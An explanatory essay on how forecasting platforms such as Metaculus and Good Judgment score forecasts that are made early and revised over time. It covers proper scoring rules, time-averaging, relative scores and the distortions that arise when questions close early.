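# Crediting forecasts that were issued early and revised over time

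## What does it mean to score a forecast that was early?

Forecast scoring means grading predictions against what later happened. Meteorologists developed much of the method, including a formula that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and online platforms and research tournaments now apply it to politics, business and technology. Each forecast gives the probability of a precisely defined event, such as a 60% chance that a certain bill becomes law by the end of October. No single outcome can prove that number right or wrong, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. Grading forecasts fairly therefore requires a formula and, preferably, many questions.

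Forecasters also revise their forecasts, so timing matters. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) reproduces the US National Hurricane Center's daily forecasts for New York City as Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012. The center put the probability that winds above 34 knots would reach the city in the 24 hours from 8 am on 29 October at 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and then 92%. The winds did reach the city. The last forecast was the closest to the truth, but the center issued it at 11 am on the 29th, three hours into the period it covered.

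A standing forecast is the probability a forecaster has on record at a given moment. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a public forecasting website, gives the usual convention that a prediction stands until its author updates it. Someone who enters 70% on Wednesday and does nothing on Thursday is scored on 70% for Thursday. Resolution is the moment when whoever runs the question officially settles the answer.

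### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that the obvious rule, which awards the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, can reward her for misreporting her beliefs. Under this rule, a 70% forecast of sun scores 0.7 if the sun shines. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those figures, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected score is 0.70.

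A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952 and the name to 1968. They call a rule "strictly proper" only if every other report gives a worse expected score. The two most widely used rules are both strictly proper.

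The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln p$$

A perfect forecast gets 0 and everything else is negative. The Brier score measures squared distance instead. With $f_c$ as the probability given to answer $c$, and $o_c$ equal to 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_c (f_c - o_c)^2$$

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is $2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst, though some writers halve it. Unlike the Brier penalty, the log penalty has no upper limit, so in practice the two differ most at extreme probabilities. Going from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

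To see why the log score rewards honesty, take someone who believes an event has a 60% chance and is wondering what number $q$ to report. Her expected score is

$$0.6 \ln q + 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening and reports a probability $q$, their expected log score is $0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q)$. This is −0.673 at $q$ = 60%, −0.778 at 80% and −0.693 at 50%. Its slope, $0.6/q - 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q$ = 60%. The same argument works for any other belief, so forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

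This guarantee covers only what a forecaster says at a given moment, so she can be honest every time she speaks and still decide that speaking in month nine suits her better than speaking in month one.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose a question stays open for ten months and resolves Yes on the planned closing day. At the start, public information supports a probability of 20%. Ana forecasts 60% on the first day and never changes it. Ben stays at 20% for five months and then goes to 60%. Cal stays at 20% for eight months and then goes to 90%. The simplest way to grade them is to score only each person's last forecast.

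| Forecaster | Months 1–5 | Months 6–8 | Months 9–10 | Log score of last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% | −0.511 |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 60% | −0.511 |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 90% | −0.105 |

Ana and Ben get exactly the same score, so Ana gets no credit for being five months earlier. Cal, who agreed with the starting probability for four-fifths of the time the question was open, scores much better than both.

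The result depends on when the grader looks. Metaculus publishes "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one specified time, usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. A spot score taken in month three would give Ana −0.511 and Ben and Cal −1.609 each. In month seven, Ben would have the same score as Ana, and Cal would still have −1.609.

Averaging over several days doesn't necessarily fix this, because the result depends on which days are included. The usual Brier score in tournament research covers only the days from a forecaster's first prediction onward. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives a two-day example in which one person says 75% on both days and another says 75% on the second day only. Both score 0.125. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 studies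 of forecasting skill, 19 of which used the plain Brier score, and notes that forecasters can improve their results on it by waiting for more information before forecasting.

### Why earliness might deserve credit

Most people feel that Ana deserves more credit than Ben. There are at least three separate reasons to think so, and they don't always favour the same person.

An early forecast leaves time to act. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning its match with what happened, from its value, meaning its benefit to people who make decisions with it. Lead time belongs to value, and there is decent evidence that it can matter more than accuracy. *The Value of Forecast Improvements* (Anand, 2023) matched winter weather advisories to road crashes in 11 US states from 2008 to 2018. It compared days within the same county and month,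 controlling for both forecast and actual weather. Each extra hour of warning cut that day's crashes by about 0.5%, even though the snow forecasts behind the earlier advisories were less accurate. With more warning, people visited fewer places, and in Iowa, where Anand had data on snowploughs, the crews did more work. The published version, *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025), adds that the benefit of a further hour does not shrink as lead time grows.

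That result may not apply to other hazards. Anand also cites a study of tornado warnings by Simmons and Sutter, which suggested that giving people more notice does not reduce injuries or deaths once they have some warning. Perhaps ten hours' notice helps a driver but not someone who only has to reach a cellar. Either way, extra notice helps only people who hear the forecast, believe it and can do something useful with the time.

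Another reason to credit early forecasts is that they are harder, so a good one may reveal skill. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, note that accuracy should rise as relevant information builds up before resolution, which makes it awkward to compare people who forecast the same event at different times. Schuler and colleagues give the example of a company predicting its industry's sales, where an error of 1% is more impressive 365 days before the figures come out than five days before. Gneiting and Raftery warn more generally that scores from different sets of situations mix up how predictable the situations were with how good the forecaster was. The same problem arises when comparing scores from month one and month nine of a single question. It is possible to adjust for the difference. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) estimated forecasters' underlying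 skill in a geopolitical tournament with a model that accounts for how long before resolution each forecast was made.

The remaining reason to credit an early forecast is that somebody had to find the information. If Ana spent a week reading committee minutes and Ben moved to 60% because he had read Ana, then Ben's forecast depends on her work. A score that treats them alike encourages everyone to wait for somebody else to do the reading. The forecasting site Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it.

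Small changes to the story show that these reasons can apply separately. If Ana had written down 60% on the first day and sealed it in an envelope until the question closed, her forecast would have been just as hard to make, and so equally good evidence of skill, but nobody would have gained time from it or learned what she had found. If a stranger had read Ana's published forecast on the second day and taken it to a town council that had never heard of her, the council would owe its head start to him, though he would have shown no forecasting skill and found out nothing about the event. If Ben had never seen Ana's forecast and had reached 60% through his own reading in month six, he would have shown some skill but added little to the information the public already had.

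The reasons can even justify opposite weightings of early and late errors. Two more forecasters on the same question might give 80% for the first half and 40% for the second, and 40% and then 80%. The one who began at 80% is more useful to someone who has to decide in month three. Schuler and colleagues rank the other forecaster higher, because they think being right while the question is hard and wrong once it is easy suggests that the early success was luck. In their view, a measure of skill should therefore penalize late errors more heavily than early ones.

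They consider the objection that decisions often rest on early forecasts, and reply that lucky early calls will be followed by unlucky ones, so only real foresight helps a manager consistently. That is a fair answer for someone hiring on the basis of a long record. It is much less useful to someone who must decide in month three with the forecasts available then, and it is hard to reconcile with Anand's advisories, which did more good early despite being less accurate. The disagreement is over what the score is for. A buyer of advice should weight the periods when decisions are made, and a recruiter should weight the periods when performance best separates skill from chance.

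### Early, confident, first, or well connected

Several other qualities can be mistaken for earliness, most easily confidence. If Ana had said 95% on the first day, she would have finished with a log score of −0.051 and seemed remarkably prescient. But she believed 60%, so by her own estimate a report of 95% had an expected score of −1.229, worse than both the −0.673 she could expect from reporting 60% and the −1.055 from leaving the number at 20%. An early date doesn't excuse overconfidence either. Regnier shows that in a forecasting system that makes full use of its own information, a 90% forecast comes true nine times in ten whether it is issued early or late. Early forecasts that extreme should be rarer.

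A forecast is early if it was published long before the question resolved, whether or not it was the first. If a hundred people say 60% on the day the question opens, all of them are early, and the one who posted at 9:01 has done nothing the others haven't. If nobody moves to 60% until month nine, someone will still be first, but that forecast won't be early. Only published forecasts can be scored, so a forecaster who privately believed 60% all along gets no credit for the time before publishing it.

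An early forecast may also rest on private information. Ana may have read public documents better than anyone else, or she may have a cousin on the committee, and her record would be the same either way. The cousin's tip gives a decision-maker just as much time, but it is weak evidence of how well Ana will do on the next question. Hirshleifer (1971) argued that superior information can reward its holder even when it has no social usefulness, and distinguished foreknowledge of what events will reveal anyway from discovery of what would otherwise stay hidden. Most forecasts with a resolution date are foreknowledge. Everyone will know the answer in October, so the public gain from Ana's finding depends on what somebody can do with it before then, and her private gain may be much larger.

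Three kinds of score treat Ana's head start differently. A time-averaged log score averages the score of each person's current forecast over the question's planned life, so the months that Ben and Cal spent at 20% count against them. In a prediction market, Ana can pay 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes, and her profit depends on the price she paid. Measures of marginal contribution compare the group's forecast with what it would have been without her.

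## What does a log score averaged over time pay the early forecaster?

A time-averaged log score counts each forecast in proportion to how long it stood. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the forecast standing at time $t$ gave to the answer that turned out to be right. If the question runs from time 0 to a planned close at time $T$, the score is

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \ln p(t)\,dt$$

Ana forecast 60% for all ten months, so she gets −0.511, the same as on her last forecast alone. Ben spent half the time at 20%, where the log score is −1.609, and half at 60%, so he averages −1.060. Cal, who came first when only the last forecast counted, now comes last with −1.309 because he spent eight months at 20% and only two at 90%.

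The gap between two people's scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by the share of the time the question was open for which that ratio held. Ana gave Yes three times the probability Ben did for half that time, so her lead is 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.549. Her lead stops growing when Ben reaches 60%. If he had caught up within a week, she would have led by only about 0.025.

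By the same arithmetic, early mistakes lower a forecaster's score. If the question had resolved No, Ana would have finished 0.347 behind Ben, because her forecast would have been further from the truth for the same five months. Given her own estimate of a 60% chance, she could expect to score 0.191 higher by publishing it on the first day than by matching Ben's 20% until month six.

The forum post *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* interprets such an average as the score you would expect at a random moment while the question was open. This average suits a reader who might look up the forecast at any time.

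### Scoring against the other forecasters

A raw average of −0.511 is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the question was. The Peer score, which Metaculus uses for its tournaments and some of its medals, deals with this by subtracting the average log score of everyone else on the question:

$$\text{Peer score} = 100 \times \left(\ln p - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th of $N$ other forecasters gave to the right answer. Metaculus then averages this over time too.

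| Forecaster | Months 1–5 | Months 6–8 | Months 9–10 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +110 | +55 | −20 | +67 |
| Ben | −55 | +55 | −20 | −15 |
| Cal | −55 | −110 | +41 | −52 |

Ana's score grows at a rate of 110 while she is alone at 60%. The rate halves when Ben joins her and turns negative when Cal overtakes them both. If Cal had stopped at 60% in month nine, none of the three would have gained any points from then on, but Ana would have kept the points she already had. A score of +67 is very good, given that the median Peer score on Metaculus's yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions was +2 as of November 2023.

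The scores on a question sum to zero, so Ana loses points if she persuades Ben. If she had explained her reasoning on the first day and Ben had moved to 60% at once, she would have finished with +40 instead of +67. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that relative scores discourage people from sharing information. They suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research tournaments, have blank comments. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds that site's software, agrees that forecasters have a reason to withhold evidence but points out that they can't hide their probabilities. Seeing those probabilities helps people who already know which forecasters to trust, but it doesn't give them the evidence.

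### What Metaculus does with silence

Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with a fixed guess of 50% on a yes-or-no question:

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln p - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}$$

Ana's time-averaged score is +26, Ben's is −53 and Cal's is −89. Metaculus counts the time before a person's first forecast as 0 in both the Baseline and Peer scores. A Baseline score of 0 is what a forecast of 50% would have earned, and a Peer score of 0 is what the geometric mean of the other people's probabilities would have earned.

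Waiting can therefore look like the better choice in hindsight. If Ben had made no forecast until month six, his Baseline score would have been +13 rather than −53. But he couldn't have known that in month one, when he believed Yes had a 20% chance. Given that belief, forecasting 20% had an expected Baseline score of +28, compared with 0 for not forecasting. Metaculus accordingly advises anyone who expects to score above zero to predict as early as possible.

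How much this matters depends on how the site combines the scores. On Metaculus, a person's coverage of a question is the share of its lifetime during which they had a forecast standing. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the ranking for Peer Accuracy medals divides the sum of a person's Peer scores by the sum of their coverages, and treats any total coverage below 30 as 30. Before 2024 the site took a plain average over questions, which discouraged people from joining late. If someone with an average of +20 on 40 questions joined a new one halfway through, and was again 20 points better than the others from then on, they would get +10 for that question and their average would fall.

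Dividing by coverage fixes that problem, but it also removes much of the reward for being early. A forecaster who joins 150 questions for only the last fifth of each has a total coverage of 30. If she is 20 points better than the others during that time, she ranks level with someone who was 20 points better throughout 30 whole questions. Forecasting early improves a forecaster's rank only if she beats the others by more at the start than she would later.

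Tournaments reward early entry much more heavily. Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each entrant's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Entrants with negative totals get nothing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, which announced the change for Metaculus, Sylvain compares two equally good forecasters in a 30-question tournament with a $1,000 prize pool. The one who takes part throughout totals 1,200 points and wins $762, while the one who joins halfway totals 600 and wins $190. The late entrant now wins about a quarter as much as the early one, compared with about 39% under the old rules.

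Metaculus chose to base prizes on the square of a forecaster's total score partly because of how this treats latecomers. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that prizes proportional to the total itself spread the money too thinly. Prizes based on an exponential of the total could concentrate it enough, but a good forecaster who joined halfway would then have received only 3% of her full prize, and better forecasters would have lost more for the same delay. With squaring, everyone who covers half the tournament gets a quarter of their full prize. However, the expected square of a total rises with its variance as well as its mean, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting her beliefs to take on more risk. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

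### Good Judgment's version

Good Judgment averages daily Brier scores instead of log scores. Lower is better, and Ana gets 0.32, Ben 0.80 and Cal 1.03, the same order as with log scores. How a score treats days without a forecast matters more than which formula it uses. The plain average leaves those days out, so Ben would have tied with Ana if he had made no forecast until month six.

The platform's Accuracy Score closes this gap. According to Schuler and colleagues, on each day a person has a forecast standing, it subtracts the median of all the forecasters' Brier scores from that person's score. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open to forecasts. A day without a forecast adds nothing, which BenRoesch says amounts to getting the median score. Ana would have −0.48, Ben 0 and Cal +0.23. Ana's whole advantage comes from the first five months,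 because once Ben joins her, their shared score is the median.

BenRoesch adds that copying the crowd becomes pointless, because it scores the same as not forecasting. This holds for a score measured against the median score, at least on a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, where the median forecast always gets the median score. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when a score instead subtracts the average of the others' scores, copying the crowd's average forecast is never worse than not forecasting, and is better whenever people disagree. The Peer score also subtracts an average. If two people stand at 20% and 60%, a third who enters 40% without reading anything gets +14 if the answer is Yes and +6 if it is No, and a copier who arrives early collects these points for longer.

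Schuler and colleagues also object that the Accuracy Score rates someone who is wrong for two days worse than someone who is wrong only on the second, even though the first day was harder. Their alternative multiplies each day's Brier score by the square root of the day's number, counting from when the question opened, so later errors count more. It also assigns the worst possible Brier score, 2, to every day without a forecast. Even a guess of 50% scores 0.5, so forecasters have no reason to wait.

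### Which weights keep a score honest?

A scorer can make early months count for more, or for less, without giving anyone a reason to lie. Suppose month $t$ has weight $w_t$, and the organizer announces all the weights before the question opens. A forecaster who believes in month $t$ that Yes has probability $b$, and reports $q$, can expect that month to contribute

$$w_t\,\bigl[b\ln q + (1-b)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

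The weight multiplies the whole expression, so it changes how much the report matters but not which report is best, which is still $q = b$. The total is a sum of such terms, so a forecaster gets the best expected total by reporting her true probability every month. Even someone who never intends to come back should enter her true probability, provided that the question can't end early.

If the first five months count double, Ana's lead over Ben grows from 0.549 to 0.732. Schuler and colleagues' square-root weights, applied month by month, cut those five months' share of the weight from 50% to 37%. Cal would beat Ana on the log score only if the last two months got more than 73% of the weight. All of these scores are proper, so the organizer has to use the purpose of the forecasts, not properness, to decide how much credit an early forecast deserves.

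Metaculus likewise says that time weights should be equal or at least "decided in advance". In its tournament rules, Metaculus (2022) let organizers set how much each day counted towards coverage and told forecasters the weights. An organizer could put all the weight on the opening days.

Weights that depend on the answer distort what people report. Suppose the organizer promises double credit for early forecasts only if the answer is Yes, perhaps because early predictions that nothing will happen seem less impressive. Ana, who believes the probability of Yes is 60%, would then maximize $2 \times 0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q)$ by reporting 75%.

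Another option is to give early forecasts a bonus when other people later come round to them. This would reward Ana for predicting opinion, though it seems to capture what was good about her forecast, which was at 60% five months before Ben's. Suppose she believes the probability is 60%, expects the crowd to be at 40% in month six, and will have the squared distance between her forecast and the crowd's subtracted from her log score. Her best report on the first day is then about 53%, or about 46% if the penalty is five times as large.

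This does little harm in one case, when Ana is sure that the crowd will eventually learn everything she knows and weigh it properly. She should then expect its future forecast to equal her own on average, so a squared-distance penalty leaves 60% as her best report. Even then, a prize for landing within five points of the crowd could still lead her to misreport. If she expects the crowd to be at either 95% or 5% by month nine, a report of 60% is certain to miss, so she does better to report 95%. When the crowd is slow or stubborn, which is when an early dissenter is most useful, either bonus rewards her for moving towards its mistake.

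Agreement with the crowd can still be useful evidence about a forecaster when no money depends on it. Himmelstein (2021), in a talk on proxies for forecasting accuracy, compared ordinary Brier scores with a version that scores forecasts by how close they are to the crowd's. The two had a correlation of 0.56 across individual forecasts. A researcher could use such a measure before any outcomes are known, but paying people by it would give them a reason to copy the crowd.

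### Adding scores over questions and adding them over days

People call a score "cumulative" whether it adds up results from many events or from many days of one event. The two sums look alike but have very different value as evidence.

Take ten different events that all happen, to each of which Ana gave 60% and Ben 20%. Multiplying Ana's probabilities together gives the probability she assigned to the whole sequence, as long as the events are independent or she made each forecast knowing how the earlier ones had turned out. Adding log scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, so

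$$\sum_i \ln p_i^{\text{Ana}} - \sum_i \ln p_i^{\text{Ben}} = \ln\frac{\prod_i p_i^{\text{Ana}}}{\prod_i p_i^{\text{Ben}}}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the standard statistical measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Here the gap is 10 × ln 3, or about 11, which means the record is about 59,000 (3 to the tenth power) times more probable on Ana's numbers than on Ben's. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the "weight of evidence", and Philip Dawid later based a theory of statistics on judging forecasters by sequences of predictions like these.

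For the single question, adding up monthly log scores puts Ana 5 × ln 3 ahead of Ben, which would correspond to a ratio of 243. Adding up daily scores would give a ratio with more than 70 digits. But scoring more often can't create evidence, because every score uses the same outcome. The Yes outcome favours Ana over Ben by 3 to 1 on their forecasts from month one, and favours neither on their forecasts from month seven. The time average avoids this inflation. Ana's lead of 0.549 corresponds to a ratio of 1.7, the geometric mean of 3 and 1 over the two halves.

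One early success is very weak evidence of skill, however long the forecast stood. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance, measured across many questions to reduce the role of luck. Even then, related questions can partly repeat one another, so ten questions about the same war are not ten independent tests. Metaculus typically changes a tournament question's weight when it finds the question highly correlated with others.

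Some contests deliberately add up scores over the time a question is open. *Predict Scoring FAQ*, from the basketball statistics site Cleaning the Glass, describes a game that compares each player's standing forecast with the crowd's median for every hour a question is open. An early forecast on a season-long question can therefore win or lose far more points than one on a short question. The site justifies this by saying that short questions are much easier. This is a sensible way to reward long-range forecasting, and it is proper if the site fixes each question's length beforehand. But it lets a few long questions dominate the ranking, because points accumulate much faster than evidence of skill.

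### Does averaging reward diligence more than judgement?

Forecasters often complain that time-averaging measures how often they log in, and they are partly right. Suppose a question is about whether a volcano will erupt within ten months, with the risk spread evenly over the period. Two forecasters start at 20%, and no eruption comes. One never updates and gets a score of ln 0.8 = −0.223. The other lowers her forecast as the remaining time shrinks and gets half that penalty, −0.112. Her updates show that she can do the arithmetic and remembers to log in, but they show no insight into volcanoes. A third forecaster, who starts at 10% and never updates, gets −0.105, so in this case regular updating improves the score almost as much as a noticeably better opening forecast.

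If these three are the only forecasters on the question, the first two finish about 17 points apart on the Peer scale. That gap is small compared with Ana's 82-point lead over Ben, but large compared with a median Peer score of +2. A keen forecaster can also look for questions that others have neglected and earn points by having a more up-to-date forecast than theirs.

*Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), which explains the reasoning behind Metaculus's rules, acknowledges that people who lack the time to update may get poor scores whatever their judgement, which makes good judgement harder to measure. Metaculus keeps the average because it wants to give the public accurate forecasts in real time, and averaging gives forecasters a reason to keep theirs up to date. This makes sense for a site that publishes live probabilities, because a reader who looks up the volcano question in month nine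 is badly served by a forecast from month one, however shrewd it was. The case for averaging is weaker when someone uses the scores to decide whom to hire.

The same document discusses ranking people by a spot score, taken either just before the site first reveals the crowd's forecast or after a tenth of the question's life. Nobody would need to update, and everyone would face the same amount of uncertainty. In the running example, a snapshot after one month gives Ana +110 and Ben and Cal −55 each, so it doesn't distinguish Ben, who moved in month six, from Cal, who waited until month nine. Ana's score also wouldn't fall if she missed whatever took Cal to 90%, and nobody would have a reason to keep a forecast up to date after the snapshot.

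An organizer can combine the two approaches by putting half the score's weight on the snapshot and spreading the other half over the question's life. The score is still proper because the weights are fixed in advance. It would give Ana +89, Ben −35 and Cal −54. A site could also let people enter a forecast that falls on a schedule as the deadline approaches, which would save the volcano forecasters most of their logins without changing the scoring rule.

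## What happens when a question ends early, or cannot be settled in time?

Ana, Ben and Cal's question resolved on its planned closing day. Many questions don't, and the closing day often depends on the answer. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If someone lands in 2028, the answer is Yes and the question can close then. If nobody lands in 2028, it stays open, because somebody still might in 2029. Almost any question of the form "Will X happen by year Y?" can close early only with Yes, unless something makes X impossible.

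Ending a question as soon as the event happens causes trouble for a site that averages each person's scores over the days the question was open. The first month's forecast makes up the whole average if the event happens that month, but may make up only a fiftieth of it if the event never happens. Like a promise of extra credit for early forecasts when the answer is Yes, this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the event's probability.

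### How an honest 10% becomes 74%

Sempere and Lawsen prove that the exaggeration can be large. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster reports $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% from then on.

They use the halved Brier score, for which lower is better. If the answer is Yes, the question was open for only two weeks, so the forecaster's average penalty is $(1-p)^2$. If the answer is No, those two weeks are 2/52 of the average and the other fifty weeks add nothing. The expected penalty is

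$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9\times\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest where $0.1(1-p) = 0.0346p$, which gives $p$ = 74%. It is 0.081 for an honest report of 10% and 0.026 for a report of 74%. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the best report is still 74%.

The result is easier to see in odds. The forecaster's honest odds are 1 to 9. Her first two weeks count 26 times as much after a Yes as after a No, so her best odds are 26 to 9. More generally, suppose the planned close is at time $T$ and the question actually closes at time $\tau$. A forecaster who believes $b$ while the question is open should report the $q$ that satisfies

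$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times E\!\left[\frac{T}{\tau}\,\Big|\,\text{Yes}\right]$$

The last term is the average, over the ways the answer could still turn out to be Yes, of the planned length divided by the actual length. It has no upper limit. For a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, and not afterwards, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but that doesn't follow from their own formula.)

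Most risks are spread over time, which weakens the effect without removing it. If an event is equally likely on each of $n$ days, the effect multiplies the opening odds by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. Over 182 days, this factor is about 5.8, which turns an honest opening forecast of 25% into 66%.

### Did forecasters respond to it?

Sempere and Lawsen's evidence comes from a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They think the crowd's early probabilities were too high, which is roughly what the scoring rule would encourage. For comparison, they plot a forecast that starts at 66% and falls only because time is running out, and another based on Laplace's rule, which uses only how long Prayut had already served. With 2,346 days in office and 182 left before the deadline, that rule gives about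 7%.

They don't think forecasters were gaming the score on purpose. People may learn to exaggerate from the feedback their scores give them, or those who happen to exaggerate may rise in the rankings. But this is a single question. Bangkok had seen months of large protests calling for Prayut to resign, so some forecasters may have expected the protests to succeed. A better test would compare opening forecasts with outcomes across many questions that could close early, on sites with and without the flaw.

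The flaw could also affect research findings. Tournament researchers often "extremize" a crowd's average forecast, pushing it towards 0% or 100%, because this improves its score. BenRoesch reports that even very basic extremizing has helped on Cultivate Labs' platforms. Sempere and Lawsen construct a case where extremizing helps only because the scoring rule is faulty. In their example, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days. Averaged over the days the question is open, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.193 and extremized ones 0.182. Under a corrected rule, honest forecasts have the lower penalty, 0.154 compared with 0.160. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the overall effect on the research is small.

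Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already raised the problem with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the original tournament, but that other participants voted not to correct it. The company also said that the private platform its Superforecasters use has a proper rule. There is no sign that the rule has changed on the public site, from which the company recruits new Superforecasters. BenRoesch announced no change to the treatment of early closings when replying to the criticisms, and in 2025 Schuler and colleagues still described a score divided by the number of days a question was open to forecasts. Their own time-weighted score also uses those days, so it needs the same correction wherever an event can close a question early.

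Sempere and Lawsen use the Cuban missile crisis to argue that this problem matters, even though most questions don't put so much of the risk at the start. If a forecasting site had asked, as the crisis began, whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years, most of the danger would have fallen in the first few weeks. Forecasters would have had the strongest incentive to exaggerate just when an honest probability was most valuable.

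### Averaging over the planned life

The repair is to divide by the planned length of the question, whatever happens, and to give everyone a score of 0 for the time after an early resolution:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^{\tau}\ln p(t)\,dt$$

Each day now has the same weight, $1/T$, fixed before the question opens. Because the weights are announced in advance, a forecaster does best to report her true probability every day, and her reports cannot affect the days after resolution. In the two-week example, the Yes term of the expected penalty shrinks from $0.1(1-p)^2$ to $0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{52}(1-p)^2$. Both terms now have the same factor of 2/52, so the best report is again 10%.

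Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a fix for early resolutions five years before Sempere and Lawsen wrote. The site now uses the rule above, which it calls "score truncation". Confusingly, Sempere and Lawsen describe the same fix as not truncating the participation rate.

If each person's last forecast keeps being scored until the planned close, 74% becomes the best report again in the two-week example. Someone who was at 80% when the event happened would keep receiving the score for 80% until the deadline, which in that example is exactly the same as averaging over the days the question was open.

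### An AI milestone by 2030

Suppose a question opens at the start of 2027 and asks whether an AI system will pass an agreed test of professional work by the end of 2030. Organizers run the test once a year, in December. A forecaster gives each of the four years a 10% chance of having the first pass, which leaves a 60% chance of No. As the years go by without a pass, her honest probability of Yes falls.

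| Start of | Honest probability | Best report, averaging over days open | Best report, averaging over planned life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 58% | 40% |
| 2028 | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| 2029 | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| 2030 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The faulty rule would mislead the public twice. At the start, forecasters would appear to think the milestone more likely than not, when they actually put it at 40%. Later, if the milestone didn't come, their estimate would appear to fall by 44 points when it had really fallen by only 26. Readers could easily mistake that for a collapse of confidence in AI, though only time had passed.

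Averaging over the planned duration also has a drawback: a forecaster who thought an event likely earns more if it happens later. Suppose Ana gives the milestone an 80% chance, Ben gives it 20%, and a system passes in December 2027, after the question has been open for one year of a planned four. On the Baseline score, where a 50% forecast earns 0, Ana's forecast scores +68 and Ben's scores −132. Those are their final scores when averaged over the year the question was open. Averaged over the planned four years, Ana gets +17 and Ben gets −33. If the milestone had arrived in December 2030 and neither had changed their forecast, they would have received the full +68 and −132, four times as much.

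Sempere and Lawsen note that this surprises new Metaculus users often enough that the site added a help entry about it. Ana's complaint is understandable, but her forecast was scored for only one year out of four, and Ben's loss shrinks in the same proportion as her gain. The site could give everyone +100 for the remaining three years without weakening the incentive to be honest, since nobody's forecast would affect the bonus. Ana would then finish with a higher score, +92, but Ben, who had said 20%, would get +42, and the gap between them would still be 50 points.

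An organizer who wants to reward people for predicting an early arrival should ask a separate question about it, such as whether the milestone will be reached by the end of 2027. A correct forecast on that question would earn full credit. Ana's 80% for "by 2030" doesn't show whether she expected the milestone in 2027 or just before the deadline.

The repair also doesn't stop forecasters from valuing early points more than late ones. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on CSET-Foretell, another Cultivate Labs platform, about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", the forecaster wrote, adding that a No would probably come too late to care about. Under any rule that awards points at resolution, someone who values points in 2031 half as much as points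 next year would treat a 20% chance of a Yes next year as if it were 33%, if a No would resolve in 2031.

### Scoring against other people's forecasts

Some questions resolve too late for an organizer to wait for the answer, such as whether a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Others never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. In both cases the organizer needs a substitute for the answer, and other people's forecasts are the obvious candidate.

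Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict what another group of forecasters will say, and pays them for coming close. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce accurate forecasts using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method with top forecasters on long-range scenarios and on how much various policies would reduce existential risk.

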